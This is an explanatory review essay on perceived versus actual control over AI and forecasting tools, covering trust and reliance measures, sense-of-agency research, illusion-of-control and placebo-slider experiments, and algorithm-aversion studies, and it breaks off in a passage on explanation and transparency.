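# Whether feeling in control of an AI system matters more than being right about its outputs

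## What it means to feel in control of an AI system, and to be right

People who use AI systems want correct answers and some say in what the systems do. These two wishes are usually compatible, but they conflict when a person rejects a good forecast because they cannot alter it, or prefers a worse answer that they helped produce. Psychologists, economists and researchers in human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) have all studied this conflict, but they have not always meant the same thing by control. Skinner (1996), in *A Guide to Constructs of Control*, analysed more than 100 terms for it. She built her framework on two distinctions, one of which separates objective control, subjective control and the experience of control.

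For example, a grocery owner orders bread every evening for the next day. A forecasting program uses past sales, the weather and the calendar to propose a number, say 60 loaves. The owner can send that number to the bakery or type in another.

Accuracy is how close the final decision or answer comes to the correct one, where a correct one exists. If customers want 52 loaves, the forecast of 60 missed by eight, and an owner who cut the order to 55 missed by three. But if the shop sells out by noon, nobody learns how many loaves it could have sold. Other tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence, have no obvious measure of being right. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer, and Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, make a similar point about much of what generative AI produces.

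Trust is an attitude, here the owner's expectation that the program will serve the shop well. Some researchers instead define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which for the grocer means being willing to risk stale bread. Reliance is a behaviour, such as sending the program's figure of 60 to the bakery. A tired owner with no other source of numbers may rely on a program without trusting it much, and an owner who thinks highly of the program may still order from habit. Reliance is appropriate when people accept a system's correct advice and reject its wrong advice. Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance.

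### Control, real and felt

Actual control is how much the owner's actions change what the program does or what the bakery delivers. Perceived control is the owner's belief or feeling that they can change these things, whether or not they can.

Users can also have control over a system's answer or over how the system reaches it. Outcome control is the ability to change or overrule the answer. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, describe it as being able to appeal or modify a model's predictions. The grocer exercises it by replacing the program's 60 with 70. Process control is the ability to shape how the system reaches its answer. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, which compares the two kinds of control, describes it as letting users decide which input factors and algorithms are used to train a model.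 The grocer has some process control if the program lets them leave out the fortnight when roadworks closed the street. The distinction is older than AI, as psychologists who studied legal disputes separated a party's chance to present evidence from control over the verdict.

Control over how a forecast is made may partly replace control over changing it afterwards. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reports that letting users choose a forecasting model and set its parameters can raise their satisfaction and reduce the changes they later make to its forecasts. Users do not always pick the best model, though they are often good at avoiding the worst.

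A decision right is the authority to make a choice, whatever advice one has received. The owner of an independent shop has this authority over what to order, while the manager of a chain store may not if head office places the orders. Having the right can give a person little influence in practice. An owner who must approve orders for 400 product lines at eleven at night can change any of them but will probably change hardly any. Many AI decision tools leave people with what researchers call the final say, where the AI makes a recommendation and a person can accept, change or reject it. This gives the person the decision right, but how much influence they have depends on time, knowledge and what the screen shows.

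The psychologist Daniel Wegner sorted human actions by whether people do a thing and whether they feel that they are doing it, and the two can fail to match in either direction. *The Mind's Self-Portrait*, the Association for Psychological Science's account of a lecture he gave to the association, retells his story of an American in Paris who flipped a light switch at the exact moment the Eiffel Tower lit up outside the window. Wegner called this an illusion of control. The grocer's case can be sorted in the same way.

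| | The owner's action changes the order | The owner's action does not change the order |
|---|---|---|
| **The owner feels in control** | An adjustment that counts: the owner adds 20 loaves for a street fair, and the bakery delivers 20 more. | A slider that does nothing: the owner drags "local events" to high, but the slider has no connection to the forecast. |
| **The owner does not feel in control** | An influence the owner does not notice: the owner sells leftover bread at half price every afternoon, the program counts those sales as demand, and the next forecast rises. | No say at all: the supplier's system places the order overnight, and the owner learns the number from the delivery note. |

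The idle slider is a placebo control. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) cites evidence that controls with no effect on a system can still increase users' perceived control. The problem with the half-price bread is easier to overlook. The owner has real influence but uses it badly, pushing the forecast towards a level of demand that exists only at a discount.

Control comes in degrees, although the table presents it as yes or no. A program that accepts changes of up to five loaves gives the owner some control. One owner will feel restricted by the limit and another will hardly notice it.

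### Control over a tool and agency in a life

Suppose the grocer hands the ordering over completely, stops checking the numbers and goes home at six to study for a qualification. They now have almost no control over the program, but their perceived agency, the feeling of being able to act on their life and surroundings, may well have grown. The opposite also happens, when somebody adjusts every setting in the software but feels they are losing control of the business.

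Psychologists have long measured people's general sense of control separately from their sense of control over a particular matter. In *Perceived Control*, Thompson and Schlehofer describe general measures with items such as "I have control over the things that happen to me", and specific ones that ask, for example, how much control a person feels they have over eating a low-fat diet. Research on computer use has a related division. *How does HCI Understand Human Autonomy and Agency?* (2023), a review of that literature, describes experimental work on the sense of agency, the moment-to-moment experience of causing one's own actions and their effects, alongside philosophical accounts that tie agency to a person's identity, goals and values over longer periods.

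Studies of AI often measure only one sense of "agency" or "control" and then use the word without qualification. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed chatbot users with a single item on perceived control. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied a broad sensation of capacity, which they stress is not just felt control over the tool. We can infer little about one from a result about the other. Users' own definitions also vary. In the small exploratory study in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), people who were asked what a sense of agency meant in creative work with AI mentioned process control six times, decision control four times and ownership three times.

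### Three questions in one

Whether feeling in control matters more than being right is really three questions, which call for different evidence. The first is what drives people's use of AI, which researchers can answer by watching what people choose. The second is whether control improves results, which requires comparing decisions with correct answers. The third is whether control is worth having for its own sake, even when it doesn't improve the decision. Sales data can't settle that question, because the answer depends on what people have reason to want.

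Some invented figures for the grocer show how the answers can differ. Suppose the program's forecasts miss the day's demand by six loaves on average, the owner's unaided guesses miss by 12, and the owner's adjusted forecasts miss by eight. Suppose also that the owner would refuse to use a program that allowed no adjustment. Control then drives use, because without it this owner goes back to guessing. Whether control improves results depends on the comparison, since the adjusted forecasts are more accurate than the guesses but less accurate than the untouched forecasts. Whether control is worth having depends on how much the owner values a say in their own shop. One person may reasonably accept two extra loaves of error for that, and another may find it silly.

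The error could also have fallen. A grocer who knows about the street fair might bring it down to five. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* mentions case studies in which managers spotted poor statistical forecasts and corrected them. Experiments are needed to show how often this happens.

If the same owner gets the slider that does nothing, they feel in control and adopt the program. Their adjustments never reach the forecast, so the orders miss by only six. The fake control does as well on use and accuracy as anything could in this example, but it deceives the owner, who wanted a say and did not get one. Anyone who thinks this is wrong already believes that control, or at least honesty about it, matters beyond its effects on uptake and error.

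The word "control" can hide the conflict. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) contrasts control as influence over other things with control as achieving what one wants. In the second sense, an accurate forecast that nobody changes gives the grocer more control, because the shelves are full and little bread goes to waste. Thompson and Schlehofer's definition of personal control, the perception that one can get good outcomes through one's own actions, partly fits this second sense. If control includes good outcomes by definition, it is hard to ask whether people would give up some accuracy to have it. The narrower meaning, influence, leaves that question open.

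### How researchers measure trust, reliance and accuracy

Researchers usually measure trust and perceived control with questionnaires. Pyae asked 153 frequent chatbot users to rate their agreement with the statement "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" on a five-point scale. Other researchers use longer, validated questionnaires. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), for example, used a modified version of the Human-Computer Trust questionnaire in *Not All Trust is the Same*. Such ratings can show that users don't feel in control even when they are happy with the results. In Pyae's survey, 78% were satisfied with their chatbot, but only 45% felt in control of it. The sample was mostly young, technically minded students, so the exact percentages may not apply to other users.

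Actual control needs a different test. Someone has to move the slider and see whether the forecast moves, or inspect the program.

Researchers measure reliance by what people do. The agreement rate is the share of decisions in which a person's final choice matches the AI's suggestion. To measure the switch rate, researchers have people decide on their own before seeing the suggestion, then count how often they adopt it when it differs from their first choice. People with the same switch rate can have very different agreement rates. Suppose two grocers use a program to help decide which of ten products to keep. The first initially agrees with the program on eight and changes her mind on one of the other two, for an agreement rate of 90%. The second initially agrees on two and changes his mind on four of the other eight, for an agreement rate of 60%. Both have a switch rate of 50%. Spillner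 and colleagues observe that high agreement may show only that a person and a system have similar intuitions.

When the answer is a number, a common measure of how much a person follows advice is the weight of advice, which is the person's shift from their first guess toward the advice, divided by the gap between the two. If a grocer plans to order 40 loaves, sees a forecast of 60 and orders 55, the weight of advice is 0.75.

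Accuracy seems easier to measure, since researchers can compare the final decision with a known answer, and 16 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed report it. But accuracy doesn't show how a person came to be right, so researchers also count over-reliance and under-reliance, mainly in two ways. The older method uses only the advice and the final decision. If the grocer was going to make a mistake anyway and the program suggests the same mistake, this counts as over-reliance, even though the advice changed nothing. A method from 2023 looks at the person's first answer and the advice, and keeps only the cases in which exactly one of the two was right. It measures how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who started out right kept their answer despite wrong advice.

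The choice matters because a person can get a good overall score just by obeying the program. If a program is right eight times in ten, a grocer who always follows it relies on it appropriately 80% of the time without exercising any judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found something similar. Adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but there was no sign that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

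Nearly all these measures come from experiments in which a person accepts or rejects advice. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have paid little attention to people's ability to contest or change the AI's assistance, which is much of what control means. Measures that depend on users' own judgement of quality are also risky, because having control can change that judgement. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) describes an earlier study in which people who could adjust a citation recommender found the same recommendations more relevant.

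The evidence is against using reported trust as a stand-in for reliance, even though a questionnaire is easy to run. Spillner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between how much people said they trusted the AI and how often they agreed with it, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Differences in trust thus accounted for about 6% of the differences in agreement. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a higher correlation, 0.425, between how much people said they relied on a system and how much they followed its advice, which still leaves more than four fifths of the variation unexplained. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, people who said they knew little about the subject reported less trust in the AI but followed it just as much as the others did. So if grocers say they would trust a forecast more with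 an adjustment box beside it, we still don't know whether they would order what it recommends, or whether they would overrule it when it is wrong.

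## How people come to feel in control, and when the feeling is false

People don't perceive their own control directly but infer it, mostly without noticing, from what they intended, what they did and what happened next. The grocer who drags a disconnected slider and believes the forecast has moved is therefore making an ordinary mistake. Wegner's American in Paris made the same kind of inference about the Eiffel Tower's lights.

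### From an action to the sense of having caused it

Suppose the owner clicks "send" on the evening's bread order and a green tick appears. *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues, 2012) describes psychologists' two main accounts of why this feels like the owner's own doing. In the first, as the hand moves, the brain predicts that the mouse button will give and the tick will then appear. It compares this prediction with what the senses pick up. If the two match, the owner feels that they caused the tick. If the tick comes three seconds late, or a red cross appears instead, the prediction fails and the sense of agency weakens.

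In the second account, which Wegner developed, people infer that they were in control after the event. The owner meant to send the order and a tick followed, so the owner infers that the intention caused the tick. The movement itself plays no special role. If this is right, a person could feel they had caused something they had only wished for, provided it happened soon enough after the wish.

Many researchers now think both accounts are partly correct. In their review, *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (2014), Limerick, Coyle and Moore describe a view on which the brain combines signals from the body with cues from the situation, and gives more weight to whichever are more reliable. When the owner types on a familiar keyboard, the prediction is precise and gets a lot of weight. When a forecasting program takes anywhere from one to 20 seconds to respond, the owner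 can't predict much, so other cues should matter more, such as a message that reads "updated with your changes".

Any of these cues can be wrong. Limerick and colleagues describe an experiment by Sato and Yasuda in which people felt a false sense of agency over an event that someone or something else had produced, because it matched what they had predicted. People can also make the opposite error. Farrer and colleagues had people steer a cursor with a joystick and bent its path on the screen. Once the path was more than 50 degrees off, people attributed the movement to another agent, although their own hands were making it. In an experiment by Desantis and colleagues, people had a weaker sense of agency over their own actions when they believed that somebody else was causing the outcome.

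Researchers also separate the feeling of agency, which arises without thought, from the judgement of agency, the considered conclusion that "I did that". A grocer who clicks through orders for 400 product lines may feel nothing in particular at each click and still conclude, if asked, that the orders were theirs.

### Measuring the feeling with a clock

Researchers can measure the judgement of control with a questionnaire. To measure the feeling, they often use a quirk of time perception. When people do something on purpose and it has an effect, the action seems to happen slightly later than it did and the effect slightly earlier, so the gap between them seems shorter. The neuroscientist Patrick Haggard named this intentional binding. When the movement is involuntary, for instance when a researcher pulls a string attached to the person's finger, the gap tends to seem longer than it was.

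In Haggard's method, participants watch a small clock whose hand goes round every 2.56 seconds. In some trials they press a button and nothing follows, in some the computer beeps without a press, and in others the press causes the beep. Each time they report where the hand stood at the press or at the beep. People make small errors even when a press or a beep occurs alone, so researchers measure binding by subtracting those errors from the ones people make when the press causes the beep.

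Coyle and colleagues used this method to compare pressing a button with tapping one's own arm. Either action caused a beep 250 milliseconds later. The button press seemed to come about 7 milliseconds late and the beep about 36 milliseconds early, for a total binding of 43 milliseconds. The total for the arm tap was 109 milliseconds, and 15 of the 18 people showed more binding with the tap than with the button. Both actions gave people the same control over the beep, but the tap apparently gave them a stronger sense of causing it.

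In a quicker method, people directly estimate the time between an action and its effect. This suits tasks that require them to look at something other than a clock. However, it is less robust and can't show whether the perceived time of the action or of the effect has shifted.

Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard (2025) call binding a debated measure of the sense of agency. In their paper, *Intentional binding decreases during learning*, binding fell as people learned when to act, at least under some conditions, although one might expect people to feel more in control as they improve. Bergström and colleagues (2022) consider it unclear whether such measures and people's own reports concern the same kind of control. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (March 2026) reports that binding followed the sense of agency when two people acted together but not when a person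 acted with a computer, which is a bigger problem for research on AI. Binding is therefore more convincing when it agrees with people's own ratings.

### What automation does to the feeling

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in which binding and ratings did agree on what happens as a machine takes over more of a task. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory, with no particular expertise in flying, supervised a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft appeared on its path, either the person or the machine had to change the heading. A message 0.75 to 2.25 seconds later showed whether the change had resolved the conflict.

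The experiment had four levels of automation. At the lowest, the participant chose the new heading, dialled it in with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. At the second, the computer chose the heading, and the participant dialled it in and engaged it. At the third, the participant only pressed the button, and at the highest, the participant only watched.

With each step up in automation, people judged the gap between engagement and message to be longer, which Berberian and colleagues interpret as a weaker sense of agency. Participants' ratings of how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, on a scale from 0 to 3, also fell at each step. At the first three levels, the button press was the same and only the amount of deciding and dialling before it changed, so people who merely approve a machine's choice seem to feel less like the cause of the result than people who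 made the choice. However, the sample was very small, and automation made no significant difference to the time estimates at the shortest delay. At the highest level, participants also had to time the gap from a light because they didn't press the button themselves.

Help from a computer doesn't always weaken the feeling of control. In a second experiment by Coyle and colleagues, 24 people used a mouse to hit either of two targets while an algorithm pulled the cursor towards the nearer one. The pull was absent, mild, medium or strong. A beep followed each hit, and people estimated the delay. Without help they underestimated it by 17 milliseconds on average, and with mild help by 16. With medium help they overestimated it by 10 milliseconds, and with strong help by 5. Between neighbouring levels, only the change from mild to medium was significant.

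Participants' comments suggest that they noticed even the mild help, but they still felt they were doing the pointing themselves. Coyle and colleagues think a computer may be able to help up to a certain point without taking that feeling away. That point is uncertain because participants' average errors differed by 26 milliseconds between mild and medium help, with standard deviations of 70 to 86 milliseconds, and the overall test only just reached significance.

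What people control may matter as much as how much help they get. Limerick and colleagues cite evidence that when people control the goal of an action, their control over the detailed movements no longer affects their sense of agency. This fits the flight task, where participants lost the choice of heading first. It fits the pointing task less well, because people chose their target at every level of help and still felt less in control when the pull was stronger.

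The pointing algorithm was also very unlikely to misread which target a person wanted. Many AI systems misread their users more often. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, a 2023 article that builds on the flight experiment, reports that an assistance system's reliability affects how much in control its operators feel.

AI systems often take over choices as well as movements. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2022 review of the sense of agency with artificial agents, treats a person's involvement in the task as critical. In one experiment it describes, people had the strongest sense of agency when they could choose among the most alternatives and the weakest when they had only one. In other research it covers, orders weakened the sense of agency in both the people who gave them and the people who obeyed them. Someone who instructs an AI system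 to act is in some ways like the person giving the order, though that research involved only humans.

According to *Rethinking personhood and agency*, a January 2026 article, AI, unlike older machines, requires users to interpret the contributions of a system that behaves much like an agent, as well as keep track of their own. Users may then feel less agency over the outcome even when their objective control is unchanged. This is more a prediction than an established result, but it is plausible because beliefs about who is acting affect the sense of agency in simpler tasks.

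Designers can also strengthen people's feeling of control by restoring small actions. In *Am I in Control?*, Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026) changed the TikTok feed for 20 people aged 21 to 28. When people had to press play to start videos, their average score on a sense-of-agency questionnaire rose from 4.56 to 5.25. When the feed instead paused after a fixed number of videos and waited for a click, the score rose only to 4.75, which could have been chance. But participants preferred the pauses to having to press play. Several sometimes opened TikTok to become absorbed in it, and one wanted to be "carried along".

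### Choosing a lottery ticket

So far, people's feelings of control have mostly followed their actual control. The psychologist Ellen Langer argued in 1975 that people can also feel in control where chance decides everything. She called this the illusion of control and defined it as an expectation of personal success higher than the real odds justify. In her best-known experiment, which Clark and Wohl (2021) describe, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets, which were cards with pictures of football players. Twenty-seven people chose their own card, and the experimenter gave 26 others a card that matched one of the chosen cards.

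Shortly before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) reports that people who had chosen their ticket wanted $8.67 for it on average, compared with $1.96 for people who had not. The choosers were also twice as likely to refuse to sell.

The prices don't show that the choosers thought they were more likely to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that people may have liked the player they picked, or may have dreaded selling a ticket they had chosen and then seeing it win. The result has also been hard to repeat. A 2015 blog post, *the illusion of the illusion of control*, cites a 1995 article in which Kühberger and colleagues tried to replicate Langer's findings in four experiments and failed.

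Klusowski and colleagues expected choice to reliably make people more hopeful about an outcome, even when it gave them no real control. They ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, and in most of them people who chose a lottery number or a chocolate were no more hopeful about it than people who received one at random. One experiment showed that the measures were sensitive enough to detect a difference. Participants had 50 cents to bet on a number. When every number had a 35% chance of winning, people bet 18 cents on average, whether they or the computer had picked the number. When the chances ranged from 10% to 60%, choosing gave people real control, and those who could pick were more confident, betting 25 cents on average compared with 20 for the others.

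In four of the experiments, choosers did rate their own chances higher. In one of these, where one of three boxes held a prize, people who chose their box gave it a 35.6% chance on average, against 32.1% among people who received a box at random. Klusowski and colleagues suspected that some people think one box is luckier from the start, regardless of the instructions.

This could produce the gap even if choosing changes nobody's mind. Suppose 30 people in 100 give the middle box a 50% chance and the other two 25% each, while the remaining 70 rate all three equally. If everyone chooses, the 30 take the middle box, and the group's average estimate for its own boxes is about 38%. If a computer assigns the boxes, only about ten of the 30 get the middle one, and the average is 33%, so the choosers seem more optimistic.

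To test this, Klusowski and colleagues asked some people for their estimates before anyone had a box. If choosing creates an illusion, people's estimates for their favourite box should be higher after they choose. In the first of two experiments, the average estimate for the favourite was 39.9% before any selection and 38.4% after people had chosen. The second experiment showed no rise either.

Monson and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 3,064 people. Among people who had chosen a box, 22.0% rated the boxes unequally, compared with 22.2% of those who had received one. By their calculation, the data were 50 times more likely if choosing made no difference. Superstition was a much better predictor: people who agreed with statements such as "The number '13' is unlucky" were more likely to rate the boxes unequally.

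Choice alone probably doesn't make people overestimate their chances. Langer proposed other causes, including familiarity, competition and active involvement. These remain open because a single draw for a small prize involves people very little. The lottery experiments also measured how likely people thought they were to succeed, which is only one part of feeling in control, since a person can feel that a choice was theirs without expecting it to win.

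### A slider that shuffles the feed

Participants in the lottery experiments were told that the draw was random, but software users rarely have such information. Social media platforms offer buttons such as "Not interested in this post", but seldom explain exactly what the buttons do or give people an easy way to check. In *The illusion of control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with an experimental feed when it came with a control, whether or not the control worked. One control was a slider for the popularity of Twitter posts, which in its placebo version put the posts in random order. It raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale compared with having no slider, according to a figure Vaccaro later supplied to other researchers.

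A one-point rise is large for a slider that doesn't work as described. It may be partly because users often held themselves responsible when the feed didn't match what they had asked for, whether the controls worked or were random. On existing platforms, however, Vaccaro and colleagues found that the controls made little difference to satisfaction. People often improvised instead, for example by scrolling quickly past what they didn't want.

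Vaccaro was also on the team that tested the effect again, in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025). The team considered four mechanisms that might make a placebo slider satisfying, and designed an experiment in which each would produce a different pattern of results. They randomly assigned 762 US adults to browse one of five versions of a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Two groups had no control setting; one saw posts in chronological order and the other saw them shuffled. A third group had a working slider, which filtered posts by number of likes. A fourth had a placebo slider, which showed a random seventh of the feed at each position. The last group had a button that only swapped the first two threads.

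Both sliders were off at the start, so people who ignored them saw posts in chronological order, as the first group did. This let the researchers separate the effect of having the sliders from the effect of using them.

| Mechanism | Why a placebo slider might satisfy people | What should happen if this is the reason | Result in the main experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expectations** | People expect the slider to improve the feed, and see the feed in that light. | People who use a slider, working or not, feel more in control and are therefore more satisfied. | Some support, with small effects |
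| **Clicking** | Past experience has taught people to associate clicking with satisfaction. | People who click anything, even the swap button, are more satisfied but don't feel more in control. | Little support |
| **Sovereignty** | People value being able to take control, even if they never do. | People who have a slider but leave it alone feel more in control and more satisfied. | Little support |
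| **Randomness** | Shuffling brings up more varied and surprising posts. | People are more satisfied with a shuffled feed even without a slider. | Little support |

The overall effect was far smaller than in 2018. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, and Hsu and colleagues still consider it plausible that there was no effect. That difference was between the group with the working slider and the group with the shuffled feed and no slider, so it does not measure the effect of the placebo slider.

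One reason the effect was small is that most people didn't use the controls. Only 28% of the people with the placebo slider used it, and 32% of those with the working slider used theirs. Using the placebo slider raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, which averages to a gain of about one percentage point across everyone who had it. The working slider did no better than the placebo at making its users feel in control. People who felt more in control were more satisfied.

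Expectations are the best supported of the four mechanisms, but the evidence is indirect. Hsu and colleagues chose not to ask people what they expected, because asking can change expectations. People also decided for themselves whether to use the slider, so those who used it may have differed from those who didn't, which was also a problem in the lottery experiments. The researchers adjusted for several differences, including people's general sense of control over their lives and their familiarity with social media, but they can't have adjusted for all of them.

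They then tried to find out why their result was so much weaker than the original. In follow-up experiments, they matched the 2018 set-up more closely by recruiting Twitter users, having some people try several versions of the feed, and labelling one slider only "Popularity". They analysed data from 123 people who browsed their own feeds. More than 60% of those with a slider used it, but average satisfaction was about the same with a working slider as with none.

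Another possible reason is that people in the 2018 study saw only ten posts at a time, so even a random slider gave them something new to read. Participants in the later experiments could scroll for more. If that explains the difference, part of the original one-point gain came from a real benefit rather than a placebo effect.

The follow-ups also complicate the result on sovereignty. In them, people with a slider tended to feel more in control even if they didn't use it, but only those who used it enjoyed the feed more. Hsu and colleagues suggest that people understood "I felt in control" in two ways. Those who left the slider alone may have meant that they could change the feed, while those who used it may have meant that they had changed it. The grocer's case is ambiguous in the same way, because an owner who could change tonight's order and one who has just changed it may both report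 feeling in control.

People have believed in other features that did nothing. Hsu and colleagues mention a writing tool with an "emotion meter" that people judged accurate even though it worked at random. They also cite experiments in which players felt more immersed in a game because they thought an AI was adapting its difficulty, when no such AI existed. These effects concern what people believe a system can do, though, not whether they feel in control of it.

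A control that does nothing can therefore make some people feel in control, but less easily than the 2018 result suggested. Displaying it is not enough to make people more satisfied, and it probably works best where they can't easily check the result. A feed sorted by popularity is hard to check because nobody knows exactly how it should look. If the grocer's slider left the forecast at 60 wherever they dragged it, they would probably notice on the first evening. If it changed the number on the screen but not the bread order, they might not notice until the bread arrived.

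## Whether being able to change an algorithm's answers makes people use and trust it

If the forecasting program lets the grocer change its number, the grocer has real outcome control, because the bakery delivers whatever they enter. Several teams of researchers have tested whether this makes people more willing to use an algorithm, usually by having them forecast something for money. It generally does, often by a lot. Whether people's forecasts become more accurate depends on how many of them would have used the algorithm anyway and how much their changes worsen its forecasts.

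### Why people turn down better forecasts

Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm that performs better than the alternative, especially after seeing it err. An algorithm here means any mechanical forecasting method, from a simple formula to a large statistical model. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015, after experiments in which people could earn money by relying on either an algorithm or human judgement. Most people chose the algorithm when they knew nothing about its record. Those who had watched it make mistakes were much more likely to choose the human forecasts, even when they had seen that those forecasts were worse.

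The three researchers' later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), discusses why. It cites Einhorn's 1986 suggestion that people expect an algorithm to go wrong sometimes but believe a person could be right every time. Dietvorst and colleagues had also found that people think algorithms are more consistent than humans but worse at spotting exceptions. A grocer may accept that the program forecasts better than they do over a year and still feel sure that tonight's forecast is wrong. If the grocer is bothered by being unable to step in, letting them change the forecast should help.

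People may also reject an algorithm because its forecasts are seldom exact. *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports 16 studies which suggest that people care more about their chance of being almost exactly right than about their average error. Suppose the grocer's customers want 40 loaves on four days in ten, 55 on three days and 60 on the other three. A program that always forecasts 55 is exactly right on three days in ten and misses by 7.5 loaves on average. Forecasting 40 every day would be exactly right on four days in ten but miss by 10.5 loaves on average. A grocer who badly wants to be right may prefer 40, and may think little of a program that is usually close but seldom exact. So we can't assume that people who reject an imperfect algorithm are trying to keep control.

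### Forecasting exam results for money

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people would be more willing to use an algorithm if they could change its answers. They reported four studies in a working paper and three in a journal article. Study numbers below follow the working paper. The article leaves out Study 2 and renumbers Studies 3 and 4 as 2 and 3.

In Study 1, 288 people in a university laboratory forecast the percentiles that 20 real American high-school students had reached on a standardised maths test. A forecast of 70 meant that the student had done better than 70% of test-takers. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and home region. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts, and the researchers told everyone that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned a $5 bonus if their average error was 5 percentiles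 or less, and $1 less for each further 5 percentiles, so somebody who used only the model's forecasts could expect about $2.

Most participants had to decide before they started whether to use the model or their own judgement for all 20 forecasts. Of those who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, only 32% chose the model, compared with 76% of those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% of those who could replace any 10 of the 20 forecasts with their own. Another group didn't have to choose, and could use each of the model's forecasts as much or as little as they liked after seeing it.

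People generally changed the model's forecasts less than they were allowed to. Those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 4.7 on average, and only 39% of those who could replace 10 forecasts replaced all 10. Both groups made smaller errors and earned more money than the group with the fixed model. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* attributes this to their greater use of the model. The fixed-model group's own forecasts were no worse, but more people in that group relied on their own forecasts instead of the model's.

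Study 3 tested how little control is enough to make people use a model. The task was the same, but the 816 participants took part online for a smaller bonus. When the model was fixed, 47% chose to use it. When people could change each forecast by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% chose to use it, respectively. These three percentages did not differ significantly, and all three groups made smaller errors than the group with the fixed model.

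The most surprising result is that letting people adjust the model's forecasts by up to 2 percentiles raised the share who used it by 21 percentage points. Even if somebody moved every forecast in the right direction, they could cut their average error by 2 percentiles at most. The bonus changed by 10 cents for every 5 percentiles, so the adjustments could earn them 10 cents at best, which can hardly explain the increase. The researchers conclude that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily more. They didn't test limits below 2 or above 10 percentiles, so the pattern may not hold outside that range.

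The preference for forecasts that people can modify may not be specific to algorithms. In a supplementary study, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were also more willing to use the forecasts of an earlier participant, who was not an expert, when they could modify them.

### Repeating the experiment

The main result has held up, though not perfectly. Cheng and Chouldechova retested outcome control with online participants in a 2023 paper whose main title is also *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. They only partly confirmed the earlier findings and point out problems in reproducing them.

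Process control, meaning a say in how the model produces its answers, reduced aversion when people could choose the algorithm for training the model, but not when they could change its inputs. On this evidence, a grocer who could pick between two forecasting methods might become more willing to use the program, while one who could only tell it to ignore the weather might not. People who had both process control and outcome control, the ability to change the model's answers, were no more willing to use the model than people who had one of them. This fits the finding that letting people make small changes to the answers works about as well as letting them make larger ones.

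*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer replication. In the study, 280 people forecast how many bicycles a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour, based on the weather, the time of day and the type of day. Demand ranged from 0 to 1,000 bikes, with an average of 190, and participants knew that the model's forecasts were off by 80 bikes on average. Of the participants who could not change the forecasts, 51.1% chose to use the model, compared with 73.9% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 50 bikes.

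Average errors also fell, from 128.3 bikes with the fixed model to 109.5 with the adjustable one. A third group, who saw all the forecasts and could change them freely, had an average error of 100.0, which was not a statistically significant difference from the adjustable group. All three averages include forecasts people made without the model, and all three were higher than the model's average error of 80. However, 68 people beat the model, and 67 of them had seen its forecasts. Some people can evidently improve on a good forecast when they see it, though most make it worse.

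### Explaining the answer instead

Designers also often suggest reducing aversion by showing people how the algorithm works. Bohlen and colleagues tested this in the same experiment by showing half the participants a set of graphs, each of how one factor, such as temperature, raised or lowered the model's forecast. The model was simple enough for the graphs to describe it completely.

Among people who had to choose whether to use the model, 63.9% of those who had seen the graphs chose to use it, compared with 60.2% of those who had not, a difference that could easily have been chance. People with the graphs also made slightly smaller errors, but Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect such a small effect reliably.

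The experiment doesn't show that explanations are useless. With samples of this size, the results are compatible with graphs having any effect from lowering uptake by about 11 percentage points to raising it by about 18, and with adjustability raising it by 9 to 36 points. There is good evidence that adjustability works, but weaker evidence that it works better than transparency, because these ranges overlap. Participants also saw the graphs only once, before they knew they would have to choose. Changing a forecast has an immediate effect, whereas a graph helps only people who make the effort to understand it, and nobody measured whether participants had studied the graphs.

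Explanations may even make people feel less in control. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026) gave 557 students, mostly in business subjects, a series of workplace decisions, such as whom to hire or which supplier to use. For each decision, half the students saw a brief AI recommendation, and the other half saw the same recommendation with six to eight points of reasoning. After each scenario, students rated statements such as "I would feel this decision is MY decision" on a five-point scale.

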